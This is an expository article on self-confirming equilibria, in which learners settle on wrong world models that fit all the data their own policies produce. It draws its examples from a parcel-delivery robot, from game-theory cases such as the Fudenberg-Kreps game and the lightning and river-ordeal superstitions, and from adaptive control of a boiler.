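# Self-confirming equilibria: wrong world models that fit all the data their own policy produces

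## How can a wrong model fit every observation?

A self-confirming equilibrium is a settled state in which a decision-maker acts optimally according to its model of the world, and the model is correct about everything those actions let it observe. The model can be wrong about everything else, and no observation will contradict it. The idea comes from game theory. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) traces it to Battigalli in 1987 and, independently, to Fudenberg and Levine in 1993. But any machine that learns from the results of its own actions can end up in the same position, whether it sets prices or delivers parcels.

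Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a clinic, either by a road, which takes 10 minutes, or over a bridge. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, how heavy its load is and whether the road is open. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, here taking the road or the bridge. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Its *world model* predicts what follows from taking an action in a given state. The model predicts a travel time for both routes, even if the robot has never crossed the bridge.

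Suppose half the parcels are light and half are heavy, and the robot always takes the road. In the long run, the pair "light load, road" makes up half of its experience and "heavy load, road" the other half, while both bridge pairs have frequency zero. These frequencies are the policy's *visitation distribution*. State-action pairs that the policy produces are *on-path*, and all others are *off-path*. Which pairs are on-path depends on the policy.

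### The loop and its rest point

Three steps repeat for as long as the robot works:

1. The robot computes, from its current model, the policy that would be best if the model were true. Acting as if the current best estimate were the truth goes by the name of *certainty equivalence*.
2. It follows that policy and records what happens.
3. It refits the model to the longer record and returns to step 1.

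Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes the same loop as a recursion. Let θ_t stand for the model at time t and G for the planning step, so that the policy is G(θ_t). The robot is in state s_t, takes the action a_t that this policy prescribes, receives a reward r_t and arrives in state s_{t+1}. Then

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α_t F(θ_t, s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1}),

where F is the learning rule and α_t sets the size of the correction. The important term is a_t. It appears on the right-hand side as data, but it came out of θ_t, so today's model already determines which evidence can correct it. That makes the loop a *closed loop*: actions shape the data, the data shape the model, and the model shapes the actions.

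Rawat defines a rest point of this loop as a model consistent with the data that its own policy generates. Spelled out for a self-confirming equilibrium, a policy π and a model P̂ have to meet two conditions:

- π is optimal under P̂.
- P̂ is correct on-path. If P is the true behaviour of the world, then P̂(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) for every pair (s, a) that has a positive frequency in the visitation distribution of π.

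When the first condition holds, replanning returns the same policy. When the second holds, refitting returns the same model, apart from some noise. The second condition does not constrain off-path predictions, and the first requires only that, under the model, no untried action looks better than what the policy already does. Off-path predictions that meet this requirement can be arbitrarily wrong. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026), which borrows the notion for software that solves economic models, likewise requires beliefs to be correct only on the histories that the agent's own behaviour generates. The true model, paired with the best policy for it, always meets both conditions, but other pairs can meet them too.

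### A road, a bridge and three wrong models

(a) The bridge takes 6 minutes, but the model predicts 15, so the robot takes the road, which the model predicts will take 10. The trip does take 10 minutes, so refitting changes nothing and the robot takes the road again the next morning. Both conditions hold. The robot loses 4 minutes on every delivery, yet an engineer who compared its predictions with its log would find no errors.

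(b) In the reverse case, the bridge takes 15 minutes and the model predicts 6. The robot takes the bridge, needs 15 minutes, and refits the model. It may take a few crossings for the estimate to rise above the road's 10 minutes, and each crossing takes 5 minutes longer than the road would have. The robot then goes back to the road, with roughly correct estimates for both routes.

When an error makes an action look worse than it is, the robot avoids that action and doesn't see the evidence that would correct the error. When an error makes an action look best, the robot takes the action and sees that evidence. After a long run, the remaining errors will therefore tend to be ones that undervalue an option. Some of these errors are harmless. If the bridge really took 12 minutes, the model's estimate of 15 would still be wrong, but the road would still be the right choice. Zhu, Chen and colleagues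 (2026) make the general point in *Dual-Frontier* that a tiny prediction error can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal actions, whereas a large error in something irrelevant may change no decision.

(c) In the third case, the model has both travel times right, 10 minutes by road and 15 over the bridge, but it overestimates the bridge's strength. The bridge holds 300 kilograms, the model puts the limit at 500, and the robot weighs 400 with a heavy parcel aboard. The robot takes the road every day, which is the best choice, so the error does no harm while the road is open. When the road closes, the model predicts a slow but safe crossing. The robot drives onto the bridge and has an accident, which is the first evidence that the model's load limit is wrong.

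Case (c) qualifies the rule about flattering errors, because an optimistic error is tested only if it makes the action look best. The model overstates the load the bridge can carry, but extra strength doesn't make the bridge any faster, so the error never changed the robot's choice and went uncorrected. If roads close occasionally, the pair "road closed, bridge" has a small positive long-run frequency, and the model strictly fails the definition's second condition. This helps the robot little, since it discovers the error only when it takes the bridge at the first closure.

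### Three ways for data to be missing

Sometimes the state itself never occurs. The robot has no record of mornings with a closed road or of standing in the middle of the bridge with a heavy parcel. To get one, it would first have to reach the state, which can take several unusual actions in a row or an outside event such as roadworks. The load figure in case (c) is untested for this reason.

In case (a) the robot reaches the relevant state every morning, at the point where the two routes divide, but it never takes the one action that would produce the missing number. *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (2021) contains a simple example, a system with two controls of unknown effect, B₁ and B₂. The learner starts with an estimate of zero for B₂. A greedy learner, one that always does what currently looks best, doesn't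 use a control that it estimates to do nothing. It therefore leaves the second control at zero in every episode, so its estimate of B₂ stays at zero and it never finds the optimal policy. Researchers call it *incomplete learning* when an estimate converges to a wrong value because the system stops producing informative data.

The last gap is harder to spot because the log can look varied. Suppose the robot always brakes in proportion to its load, following the policy p = 2L, where L is the load in hundreds of kilograms and p is brake pressure in some convenient unit. The true stopping distance in metres is 5L − 2p, but a rival model uses 3L − p. Under this policy, both formulas give L metres, so at 400 kilograms both predict 4 metres, and both are right every time. If the robot instead brakes half as hard, with p = L, the true distance at 400 kilograms is 12 metres, but the rival model predicts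 8.

Formally, the gentle stop is just another action that the robot never tried in that state. The robot has often used the same pressure at lighter loads, but even a model that generalises across loads can't fill the gap, because pressure never varies separately from load. The data lacks what control engineers call *excitation*, meaning enough variation in states and actions to distinguish one model from another. Without it, the effects of pressure and load are not *identifiable*, which means that no amount of data determines them.

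*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) works this out for linear systems, in which the next state is Az + Ba plus noise, where z is the current state and a is the action. If the action is always Kz for some fixed matrix K, the next state is (A + BK)z plus noise. The data then constrain only the sum A + BK, so they can't separate how the system drifts by itself (A) from how it responds to the action (B). In the paper's simulations, models trained on such data predicted accurately for the policy's own actions and badly for others.

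Adding a little randomness to the action, with standard deviation σ, makes the two effects identifiable, but only weakly when σ is small. A model with a small excess error δ on the policy's own data can have an error of δ/σ² on actions that vary freely, which is a hundred times larger when σ is 0.1. In practice, then, the change from pairs that the data cover to pairs that they miss is gradual.

Hidden confounding also spoils predictions about alternative actions, but it is a different problem from poor action coverage. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a position paper, lists both. Suppose a human dispatcher used to send the robot over the bridge only on calm days, and nobody recorded the wind. The log would then contain plenty of bridge crossings, all of them misleadingly quick. A robot that chooses actions based on its own recorded state doesn't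 have this problem. Its data are accurate but cover only the actions it takes.

### Too little data, or a changing world?

Running the system for longer fixes an ordinary shortage of data, but it does not correct errors about actions the policy never takes. After ten thousand deliveries, the robot in case (a) can predict the road's travel time to the second, but its log still contains no bridge crossings. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for planning with a learned model: the model can be exact on everything the deployed policy visits, with all the remaining ambiguity confined to untried actions, and no number of further episodes resolves that ambiguity.

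Too little data can still introduce the error. Suppose the robot tried the bridge once, met a crowd, and recorded a crossing time of 15 minutes. A second and third crossing would have corrected the estimate, but the robot never made them because that one result made the bridge look slower than the road. The error persists because the robot's policy is to avoid the bridge.

A learner can settle on a wrong model that fits every observation even if it started with the right kind of model. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows this with a very simple learning problem. A firm spends x on advertising and sees sales of y = α + βx plus noise. The world is fixed, the firm knows that the relation is a straight line, and it updates its estimates a and b of the two coefficients by Bayes' rule. If it always spends the same x, every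 pair (a, b) on the line a + bx = α + βx predicts sales equally well.

Suppose the true values are α = 2 and β = 3, and spending x costs x²/2. A firm that maximises expected profit in the current period will spend x = b. If it believes a = 4 and b = 1, it spends 1, expects average sales of 5, and gets average sales of 2 + 3 = 5. This is a rest point because the firm's action is optimal under its belief and nothing it observes contradicts that belief. Its average profit is 4.5, but if it had known the true values, it would have spent 3 and averaged 6.5.

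One might hope that noise would shake the firm out of this, since each new sales figure nudges b and therefore x. Kaji and colleagues show that the nudges shrink too fast. A small revision of the belief produces a small change in spending, which yields even less information about the slope. For a smooth spending rule of this short-sighted type, and for almost every true pair of coefficients at which their conditions hold, the firm's estimate of the slope converges to a wrong value with probability one. (Learners whose candidate models are all false have a further difficulty, which Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, analyse. The advertising firm does not need it to go wrong, and neither does the robot.)

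The error doesn't require a changing world either, but change is a good way to produce it. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), Sutton tested three learning systems on small mazes that changed without warning. Each system built a world model and planned with it. In one experiment, a short path to the goal closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. The old model was now too optimistic, as in case (b), and the systems ran into the new wall. Two reliably found the other path after about 800 more steps, while the third earned almost no further reward.

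In the other experiment, the systems had 3,000 steps to learn a long path, and then a shortcut opened while the long path stayed as it was, which is case (a). The old model still correctly predicted the result of every step the systems took. Only one of the three systems found the shortcut. Sutton had given it an exploration bonus, a small imaginary reward for any action that grows with the time since the system last tried it. During the first 3,000 steps, when there was no shortcut to find, that system collected reward at a slightly lower rate because it spent some of its steps checking for changes.

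## What is a self-confirming equilibrium in game theory?

The robot's world model describes roads and bridges. In game theory, a player's model consists mostly of beliefs about other people, and the untested beliefs are about how those people would respond to moves the player never makes.

Game theorists draw a game with several moves as a tree. Each branching point is a decision by one player, each branch is an action, and each end point lists what every player receives. A player may have to move without knowing everything that happened earlier. An *information set* is a group of decision points that the player can't tell apart. In poker, deals that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards belong to the same information set. A *strategy* is a player's policy for the game. It specifies an action, or a probability for each action, at every information set where the player might have to move,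 including those that play never reaches.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player could do better by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, break this into two requirements: each player's strategy is a best response to a belief about the opponents' play, and that belief is correct. The belief has to be correct even about how an opponent would answer a move that nobody has ever made, and it's hard to see how anyone would learn that from experience.

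For a self-confirming equilibrium, the robot's two conditions carry over, with strategies in place of its policy and beliefs in place of its model. Let σ be the strategies that the players actually use, with σ_i for player i and σ_{−i} for everyone else. Let μ_i be player i's belief, a probability distribution over the strategies the others might be using. Then σ is a self-confirming equilibrium if each player i has a belief μ_i such that

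- σ_i maximises player i's expected payoff under μ_i, and
- μ_i gives probability one to strategies that agree with σ_{−i} at every information set that σ reaches with positive probability.

Requiring agreement at every information set, whether or not play reaches it, turns this into the definition of Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore self-confirming, but some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash. (Berk–Nash equilibrium, a later idea, weakens the requirement on beliefs further, from correct to best-fitting.)

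The economist Frank Hahn wrote about a similar idea, *conjectural equilibrium*, in the 1970s, before game theorists took up self-confirming equilibrium. In *Learning in extensive-form games I. Self-confirming equilibria* (1995), Fudenberg and Kreps gave the standard example of how mistakes about off-path play can lead to an outcome that no Nash equilibrium produces.

The definition assumes that players see how each round of the game ended, but often they see less. In a sealed-bid auction, bidders may learn only the winning bid and who made it, so more false beliefs fit what they see. The concept still rules out some behavior, such as two people repeatedly making a purely speculative trade. One of them has to lose on average, and Fudenberg and Levine point out that the loser will notice.

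### Three players who disagree

In Fudenberg and Kreps's example, player 1 can go across (A) or down (D). After A, player 2 can also go across (a) or down (d). If both go across, the game ends. If either goes down, player 3 chooses between L and R without knowing which of them did, so player 3's two decision points form a single information set. The payoffs below come from the version in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999), where x and y can be any numbers.

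| Course of play | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D or d, then L | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D, then R | 0 | 3 | x |
| d, then R | 0 | 3 | y |

Suppose player 1 believes that player 3 would choose R. Player 1 then expects to get nothing from going down, so player 1 goes across and gets 1. Suppose player 2 believes that player 3 would choose L. Player 2 also expects to get nothing from going down, and so goes across too. Players 1 and 2 hold opposite beliefs about player 3, so at least one of them is wrong. But player 3 never gets to move, so they can keep making these choices without finding out, however many times they play.

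No Nash equilibrium has this outcome. Let q be the probability that player 3 would in fact choose L. Going down gives player 1 an average of 3q, so going across, which gives 1, is optimal for player 1 only if q is at most 1/3. Going down gives player 2 an average of 3(1 − q), so going across is optimal for player 2 only if q is at least 2/3. No value of q satisfies both conditions. Whatever player 3 would do, at least one of the other two could average 1.5 or more by going down, instead of getting 1.

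### When the difference disappears

In a two-player game, every self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium, provided that each role has a single belief. Suppose player 1 is wrong about what player 2 would do at an information set that play never reaches. Player 2's action there affects nobody's payoff, so we can change it to whatever player 1 believes. We can also change player 1's unused plans to match player 2's beliefs. The players still do exactly what they did before, but both beliefs are now correct everywhere and both strategies are still best responses, so the new strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

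The construction fails in the three-player game because player 3 would have to play both R, to match player 1's belief, and L, to match player 2's.

It works again for three or more players if the game has *observed deviators*, which means that when someone leaves the expected path, later players can tell who it was. If player 3 could see who went down, they could answer D with R and d with L. Players 1 and 2 would then both be right to go across, and this would be a Nash outcome.

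The theorem also requires players to believe that their opponents choose independently of one another. Dekel and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 can stay out or enter a contest with players 2 and 3, who move simultaneously. Staying out makes sense only if player 1 expects the moves of players 2 and 3 to be correlated.

The requirement of one belief per role matters when many people take turns in the same role. Those who try an action learn what it leads to, while those who avoid it can keep believing something else. In a *heterogeneous* self-confirming equilibrium, each person's belief need only fit what that person's own choices reveal. This allows more non-Nash outcomes, even with only two roles.

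In one refinement, *consistent* self-confirming equilibrium, players occasionally meet an opponent who behaves oddly. Each player's beliefs must therefore be correct at every information set that opponents could reach by deviating while that player keeps to the usual strategy. In the three-player game, player 1 would sometimes see player 2 go down and learn how player 3 responds, and player 2 would learn the same when player 1 goes down. They could then no longer disagree about player 3's response, so the outcome (A, a) would not survive.

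Fudenberg and Levine claimed in 1993 that consistency, together with other conditions on beliefs, always leads to a Nash outcome. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample and proved the theorem under a stricter version of consistency. Their result for games with observed deviators still holds.

### When the opponent is nature

Game theorists call chance and physical fact "nature". They draw it into the game tree like a player, but its probabilities are fixed and it has no payoffs. The robot in case (a), which wrongly believes that the bridge takes 15 minutes, is playing a two-player game with nature, so its error might seem harmless and its behaviour might seem to match some Nash equilibrium.

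It doesn't, because the proof depends on changing the opponent's unused plans. That is reasonable for a human opponent, since player 2 could plan to respond as player 1 fears, and the result would be a Nash equilibrium of the same game. For the robot, the same change would require building a slower bridge. The crossing takes 6 minutes whatever the robot believes, so the only optimal policy is to use the bridge.

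Standard theory avoids the problem by assuming that players already know nature's probabilities. Without that assumption, replacing a known payoff with a lottery of the same average value can create additional equilibria, because players have to learn about the lottery by taking it. Fudenberg and Levine note this in a draft of their 2006 article, *Superstition and Rational Learning*. In the article, they call any objectively false belief a superstition and ask which superstitions can last.

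Their simplest example is a lightning game. A person can commit a crime or not, and lightning strikes with the same probability either way. For illustration, suppose the crime brings a gain of 2, a strike brings a loss of 10 and the true probability of a strike is 0.1. Obeying the law is then worth −1 on average and crime is worth +1. But someone who believes that lightning strikes every criminal expects crime to bring 2 − 10 = −8, and so obeys the law. People who obey the law are struck a tenth of the time, as they expect, and never see what happens to criminals. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the belief about lightning is false and no change to anyone else's plans can make it true.

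A whole society can be in the same position. Fudenberg and Levine's review describes work by Alesina and Angeletos on tax policy. A very high tax is good insurance if wealth comes from luck, but it discourages work if wealth comes from effort. Under a confiscatory tax, extra effort earns nothing, so only luck makes anyone rich. Voters who believe that effort doesn't matter will see that belief confirmed as long as they keep the tax. Alesina and Angeletos used this to explain why countries differ in both their taxes and their beliefs about where wealth comes from.

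Consistency does nothing for a lone decision-maker, as there is no odd opponent whose mistakes would put the robot on the bridge.

### Using what players know about each other

A player can often work out a human opponent's unseen response by thinking about what the opponent wants. Dekel and colleagues built this reasoning into a refinement called *rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium*, in which everyone knows the path of play and the payoffs. Each player must also expect every opponent to act in their own interest at any move that the opponent's own strategy doesn't rule out, even if play never reaches it.

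Player 3's payoffs now matter in the three-player game. Player 3 gets 0 for playing L. For playing R, player 3 gets x if player 1 went down and y if player 2 did.

- If x and y are both positive, R is better for player 3 in either case. Players 1 and 2 can both work this out, so player 2 goes down.
- If both are negative, L is better in either case, and player 1 goes down.
- If x is positive and y is negative, player 3's choice depends on who seems to have gone down. Player 1 can think that player 3 would suspect player 1 and choose R. Player 2 can think that player 3 would suspect player 2 and choose L. Both go across, and the disagreement survives even though everyone knows everyone's payoffs.

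The refinement does not require sensible behaviour at every point in the game. After an opponent makes a move that the known payoffs can't explain, a player may conclude that those payoffs were wrong and expect almost anything next. Dekel and colleagues show that stricter requirements would not be robust, because slight doubt about payoffs could bring back outcomes that those requirements exclude.

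Reasoning of this kind requires an opponent with interests, so a robot can't use it to work out how long a bridge takes to cross. Some changes to the theory enlarge the set of equilibria instead. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia and colleagues, 2015) shows that the set grows as players become more averse to unknown odds.

### How much patient players find out

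So far the players have learned only from their usual play. They could also experiment by taking an action that looks worse than the alternatives to check whether it really is. Fudenberg and Kreps showed that non-Nash outcomes can't last if players on the path of play try every available action infinitely often.

This is easier to achieve on the path than away from it. Fudenberg and Levine's review illustrates this with a calculation in which every player experiments with probability 1/t in round t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so a player who moves in every round experiments infinitely often. If a second player can move only when another player experiments, the chance that both experiment in round t is 1/t². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... is about 1.64, so the second player makes fewer than two experiments on average over an infinite number of rounds.

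Real players would choose how much to experiment, so Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, worked out how much rational players would want to. Their model has a very large population for each role in the game. Each person plays T rounds and then leaves, and in every round inexperienced newcomers replace 1/T of the population. People meet at random and see only how their own matches end. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, starting from beliefs that rule nothing out, and they experiment when they expect the information to be worth the payoff they give up to get it. They value a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures their patience.

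If δ stays fixed while T grows without limit, the population settles near a self-confirming equilibrium. This need not be a Nash equilibrium, because an impatient person may try an action a few times, get unlucky and give it up for good. If δ then also approaches 1, the population settles near a Nash equilibrium. A very patient person with a long life ahead loses little by testing an action, compared with the benefit of using a better one in all the remaining rounds.

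The superstition that lightning strikes criminals does not last, because young people with long lives ahead of them commit a few crimes to see what happens. They find that lightning strikes them no more often than before, so they keep committing crimes.

The theorem requires patience, which is a demanding condition, and it describes only what happens in the limit. An engineer can't use it to work out how much patience is enough or how long a life has to be. Even in the limit, it guarantees only a Nash outcome, which can still depend on false beliefs about what would happen further from the path.

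### Trial by river

The second law in the Code of Hammurabi required an accused person to leap into the river. If he sank, the accuser took his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death and he took the accuser's house. Fudenberg and Levine interpret the law as resting on a superstition that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. They ask why anyone would use such an elaborate procedure when a threat of lightning would be simpler.

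In their model, a suspect first decides whether to commit a crime. If there is no crime, the game ends and both players get 0. If there is one, an accuser either names the culprit or falsely names someone else. The person named goes into the river and drowns with probability p, guilty or not. If the person survives, the accuser is executed. Suppose, for illustration, that p is one half, that drowning or being executed lowers a player's payoff by 10, and that a successful crime and a false accusation each bring a gain of 2.

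| Choice | What the player believes it is worth | What it is really worth |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect commits a crime, accuser tells the truth | 2 − 5 = −3 | −3 |
| Accuser tells the truth | −5 | −5 |
| Accuser lies | 2 − 10 = −8 | 2 − 5 = −3 |

Accusers believe that an innocent person never drowns, so a liar is always punished. They therefore expect a payoff 3 higher from telling the truth than from lying. Suspects expect accusers to be honest, so they don't commit crimes. If accusers knew the facts, they would lie, no criminal would go into the river, and a crime would bring a net gain of 2.

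Young suspects in this society experiment by committing crimes. Honest accusers name them, and they learn that crime leaves them worse off. The accusers hold the false belief, and they act only after a crime. An accuser who tested the belief with a false accusation would expect to lose 3 now and, because crimes are rare, might wait a very long time for a chance to use the answer. Even a patient accuser may decide never to try it. *Superstition and Rational Learning* proves that this outcome can last among long-lived, very patient players.

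The false beliefs about the river and the lightning differ in how far they lie from ordinary behaviour. A would-be criminal can test the lightning belief with one unusual action, but testing the river belief requires someone to commit a crime and someone else to then accuse the wrong person. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that false beliefs two or more steps off the path are more durable than those one step off. Their proof covers games in which each player moves at most once and sees all earlier moves, with some further restrictions on ties and random play. It shows only that such a superstition *can* last, for some starting beliefs.

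Fudenberg and Levine also consider a version without a river, in which the accuser names somebody and is never punished. The accuser then lies, because he knows for certain that lying benefits him and doesn't need to experiment. The river deters lying because it puts an uncertain event between the lie and its consequences. They acknowledge a weak point in their story, which is that the accuser could be the actual criminal, who might then get to make accusations often enough for experimenting to be worthwhile.

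### Do people get stuck in the laboratory?

*Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* (Fudenberg and Vespa, 2019) tested the theory on 604 students in California. Half were senders and half were receivers, and each sender met a randomly chosen receiver in each of 120 rounds. A sender was either Red or Blue and chose In or Out. Choosing Out ended the round. If the sender chose In, the receiver then chose a square or a triangle without knowing the sender's colour. Participants knew their own payoffs but not those of the other role.

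Red senders always did best by choosing In. Blue senders did better with In than Out only if the receiver chose the square with a probability above 10/13, or about 77 percent. Receivers did best by choosing the square as long as more than a third of the senders who chose In were Red. The only Nash equilibrium therefore had all senders choosing In and all receivers choosing the square.

Fudenberg and Vespa varied only whether a sender's colour could change between rounds. In one treatment, the computer drew each sender's colour again every round. A sender would often be Red, choose In, see squares, and so learn that In was also a good choice when Blue. In the other treatment, senders kept one colour throughout, so a Blue sender who always chose Out would never see what receivers did and could keep expecting triangles.

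By the end, receivers chose the square more than 95 percent of the time. About half of the permanently Blue senders had still settled on Out, and almost all of them had collected very little information. When colours changed from round to round, slightly more than 30 percent chose Out when they were Blue.

The difference of about 20 percentage points is good evidence for the theory, because the treatments differed only in what senders could learn from their usual play. However, the 30 percent had plenty of data and still chose Out, perhaps because the few remaining triangles made In too risky for them. Some of the permanently Blue senders probably stayed out for the same reason, so an untested belief probably does not explain the choices of the whole half.

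Fudenberg and Vespa also point to an earlier experiment by Prasnikar and Roth. When players in that experiment had only partial information about payoffs, their behaviour matched a heterogeneous self-confirming equilibrium that was not a Nash equilibrium.

Mistakes in such experiments tend to cost players little. In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, Levine and Fudenberg (1997) found average losses of between $0.03 and $0.64 per player in games with stakes of $2 to $30. However, the definition of a self-confirming equilibrium allows larger losses.

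## When does an adaptive controller settle on the wrong parameters?

Control engineers found the same problem in machines, where there is no opponent to misjudge. An *adaptive controller* runs a system whose laws are not fully known and adjusts itself as data come in. Polderman (1989), in *Adaptive control & identification*, gives the example of an ore crusher. Ore that comes out too coarse goes back in, and if too much goes back, the machine stalls. The share that has to go back varies between 25 and 75 percent, so a fixed controller has to allow for the worst case. The crusher ran at 77 percent of its capacity with a fixed controller and 91 percent with an adaptive one.

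Many adaptive controllers work by certainty equivalence: they treat their current estimates as true and never choose an input for what it would reveal.

### One equation for two unknowns

Let x be the deviation of a boiler's temperature from its target, and let u be an adjustment of the heater. The next deviation is

x′ = ax + bu + w,

where a is the share of the deviation that would remain without any control, b is the effect of one unit of adjustment, and w is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The controller knows the form of this equation but not a or b. Each step costs x² + u², so both deviations and adjustments are expensive. Engineers call this *linear-quadratic* control, and the best rule for it has the form u = −kx, with a fixed number k called the *gain*. Substituting the rule into the equation gives

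x′ = (a − bk)x + w.

The data now depend on the two unknowns, a and b, only through a − bk, the *closed-loop factor*. A long enough record determines this factor to any desired precision. But every pair of estimates with the same a − bk gives the same prediction at every step, and so the same errors. The pairs that match the true value of a − bk form a straight line in the (a, b) plane, and the true plant is one point on that line.

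Suppose the controller currently estimates (a, b) as (1, 1). With a gain of k, the closed-loop factor is f = a − bk, the long-run variance of x is 1/(1 − f²), and the average cost per step is (1 + k²)/(1 − f²). Under the current estimate, f is 1 − k, and the cost is lowest where k² + k − 1 = 0. This gives k = 0.618, f = 0.382 and a cost of 1.618. While the controller uses this gain, the estimate will fit its data if the true plant lies anywhere on the line a = 0.382 + 0.618b.

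| True (a, b) | Effect of the heater | Cost with k = 0.618 | Lowest possible cost | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | as estimated | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0.618 |
| (0.382, 0) | none | 1.618 | 1.171 | 0 |
| (3.472, 5) | five times the estimate | 1.618 | 1.469 | 0.676 |

With the plant (0.382, 0), the controller's adjustments have no effect, as if the heater were unplugged. Deviations die away by themselves, but in the model, the adjustments cause this. All the model's predictions are right, including its prediction of the controller's cost. That cost is still 38 percent higher than necessary, entirely because of the adjustments.

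With the plant (3.472, 5), the loss is only about 10 percent, but the error is more dangerous. Suppose the loss from adjustments becomes negligible, so that only deviations matter, and an engineer retunes the controller using the model (1, 1), which has fitted the data for years. Under that model, the best gain is now k = 1, which should remove each deviation in one step. In the true plant, this gain multiplies the deviation by 3.472 − 5 ≈ −1.53 at each step. A deviation of 1 becomes −1.53, then 2.33, then −3.57, and after ten steps it is about 70 times its original size.

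The new data expose the error. Data from the old gain determine the value of a − 0.618b and data from the new gain determine a − b, so together they give both a and b. The controller may recover before the error has much effect if it refits at every step, but probably not if it refits once a week.

### What Borkar and Varaiya proved

These examples show that a wrong estimate can be a rest point, but not whether a learner would reach it. *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1979) answers that question for *Markov chains*, systems in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The learner has a finite set of candidate models, including the true one, and a control law for each. At each step, it finds the candidate with the highest likelihood, meaning the one that gives the observed record the highest probability, and applies that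 candidate's law.

Borkar and Varaiya proved that the estimate converges, and that the limiting candidate predicts the right transition probabilities for the actions its law chooses. If each law is optimal for its candidate, the limit meets both conditions for a self-confirming equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that the limit is the true model. In *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Campi and Kumar (1998) credit Borkar and Varaiya with the first counterexample, in which the estimate has a positive probability of converging to a false value that leads to worse performance.

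A Markov chain with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. In each period a machine either runs or stands idle. With the old setting it runs with probability 0.6, and with a new setting it runs with probability α. The learner knows only that α is either 0.5 or 0.8. The true value is 0.8. The best control law uses the new setting if α is 0.8 and the old one if α is 0.5.

The learner starts with the new setting. With probability 0.2 the machine stands idle in the first period, which makes 0.5 the likelier value. The learner then switches to the old setting, where both candidates make the same predictions, so the likelihood ratio stays at 5 to 2 forever. The learner can still get stuck after a good first period, because a running period followed by an idle one also favours 0.5, by 0.25 to 0.16. The total probability of getting stuck is about one half, and the machine then runs 60 percent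 of the time instead of 80.

More trials at the start make this less likely but do not rule it out. Polderman's monograph describes a gambler who plays two slot machines ten times each and then always plays the one with the better record. If the better machine pays nothing in its ten games and the other pays once, the gambler never plays the better machine again. A machine that pays 30 percent of the time has about a 3 percent chance of paying nothing in ten games.

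In 1974, Mandl found a condition that prevents a controller from settling on the wrong parameters. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes it as requiring any two candidates to predict different transition probabilities for every action in every state, so that every action gives the learner evidence. The condition is very strict, and the idle machine violates it because the old setting works the same way under both candidates. Any problem with one familiar option and one unfamiliar option also violates it.

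The same problem occurs in linear systems. According to Campi and Kumar, Kumar showed in 1983 that least-squares estimates can converge to a false member of a finite set, again with positive probability and with strictly worse control performance. The boiler can reproduce this. Suppose the candidates are (1, 1) and the true parameters, (0.382, 0), and that the deviation and the first adjustment are both 1. The predicted next deviation is 2 under (1, 1) and 0.382 under (0.382, 0). If the noise exceeds 0.81, which happens about 21 percent of the time, the result is closer to 2. The learner then adopts (1, 1) and its gain of 0.618, and from then on both candidates make the same predictions.

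In 1985, Lin, Kumar and Seidman argued that, for systems with one state variable, certainty equivalence can fail to find the optimal controller unless the aim is to keep the output as steady as possible.

With infinitely many candidates, the estimates can go wrong only in certain directions. A direction z is *unexcited* if the sum of (z·v)² over the whole infinite record is finite, where v is the pair (x, u) at each step. The data then carry only limited information about z. The remaining directions make up the *excited subspace*. Campi and Kumar use the theorem that, for all true systems except a set of measure zero, the least-squares estimate converges and all of its error in the limit lies in the unexcited directions.

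For the boiler with a fixed gain, the unexcited direction is (k, 1), because kx + u is then always zero. The estimate (1, 1) differs from (0.382, 0) by exactly (0.618, 1), and from (3.472, 5) by −4 times that. (The theorem permits a wrong limit but doesn't say how often one occurs, which depends on how fast the information runs out.)

### Why a confirmed model never promises too much

For each of the three plants in the table, the lowest achievable average cost is no higher than the model (1, 1) predicts. The same relation holds between the true system and any self-confirmed model, and the proof takes three steps. Let J(M, π) be the average cost of using policy π in a system M. Let M° be the true system and π° its best policy, and let M̂ be the learner's model and π̂ the best policy for M̂.

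1. The model is right about everything that happens under π̂, so it also predicts the cost of π̂ correctly: J(M̂, π̂) = J(M°, π̂).
2. In the true system, π̂ cannot do better than the best policy: J(M°, π̂) ≥ J(M°, π°).
3. Therefore J(M̂, π̂) ≥ J(M°, π°).

The left side of the last line is the lowest cost possible under the model, and the right side is the lowest cost possible in the real system. A self-confirmed model can be right or too pessimistic about the best achievable performance, but never too optimistic.

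The inequality applies only to the best performance the model predicts. The model can still greatly overestimate how well a policy would perform if that policy isn't optimal under the model. With the original cost weights, the model (1, 1) predicts that a gain of 1 would have a cost of 2 per step, but in the plant (3.472, 5) that gain makes the deviations grow without limit. The gain became optimal under the model only when the weight on control changed. The robot came to harm on the weak bridge in the same way.

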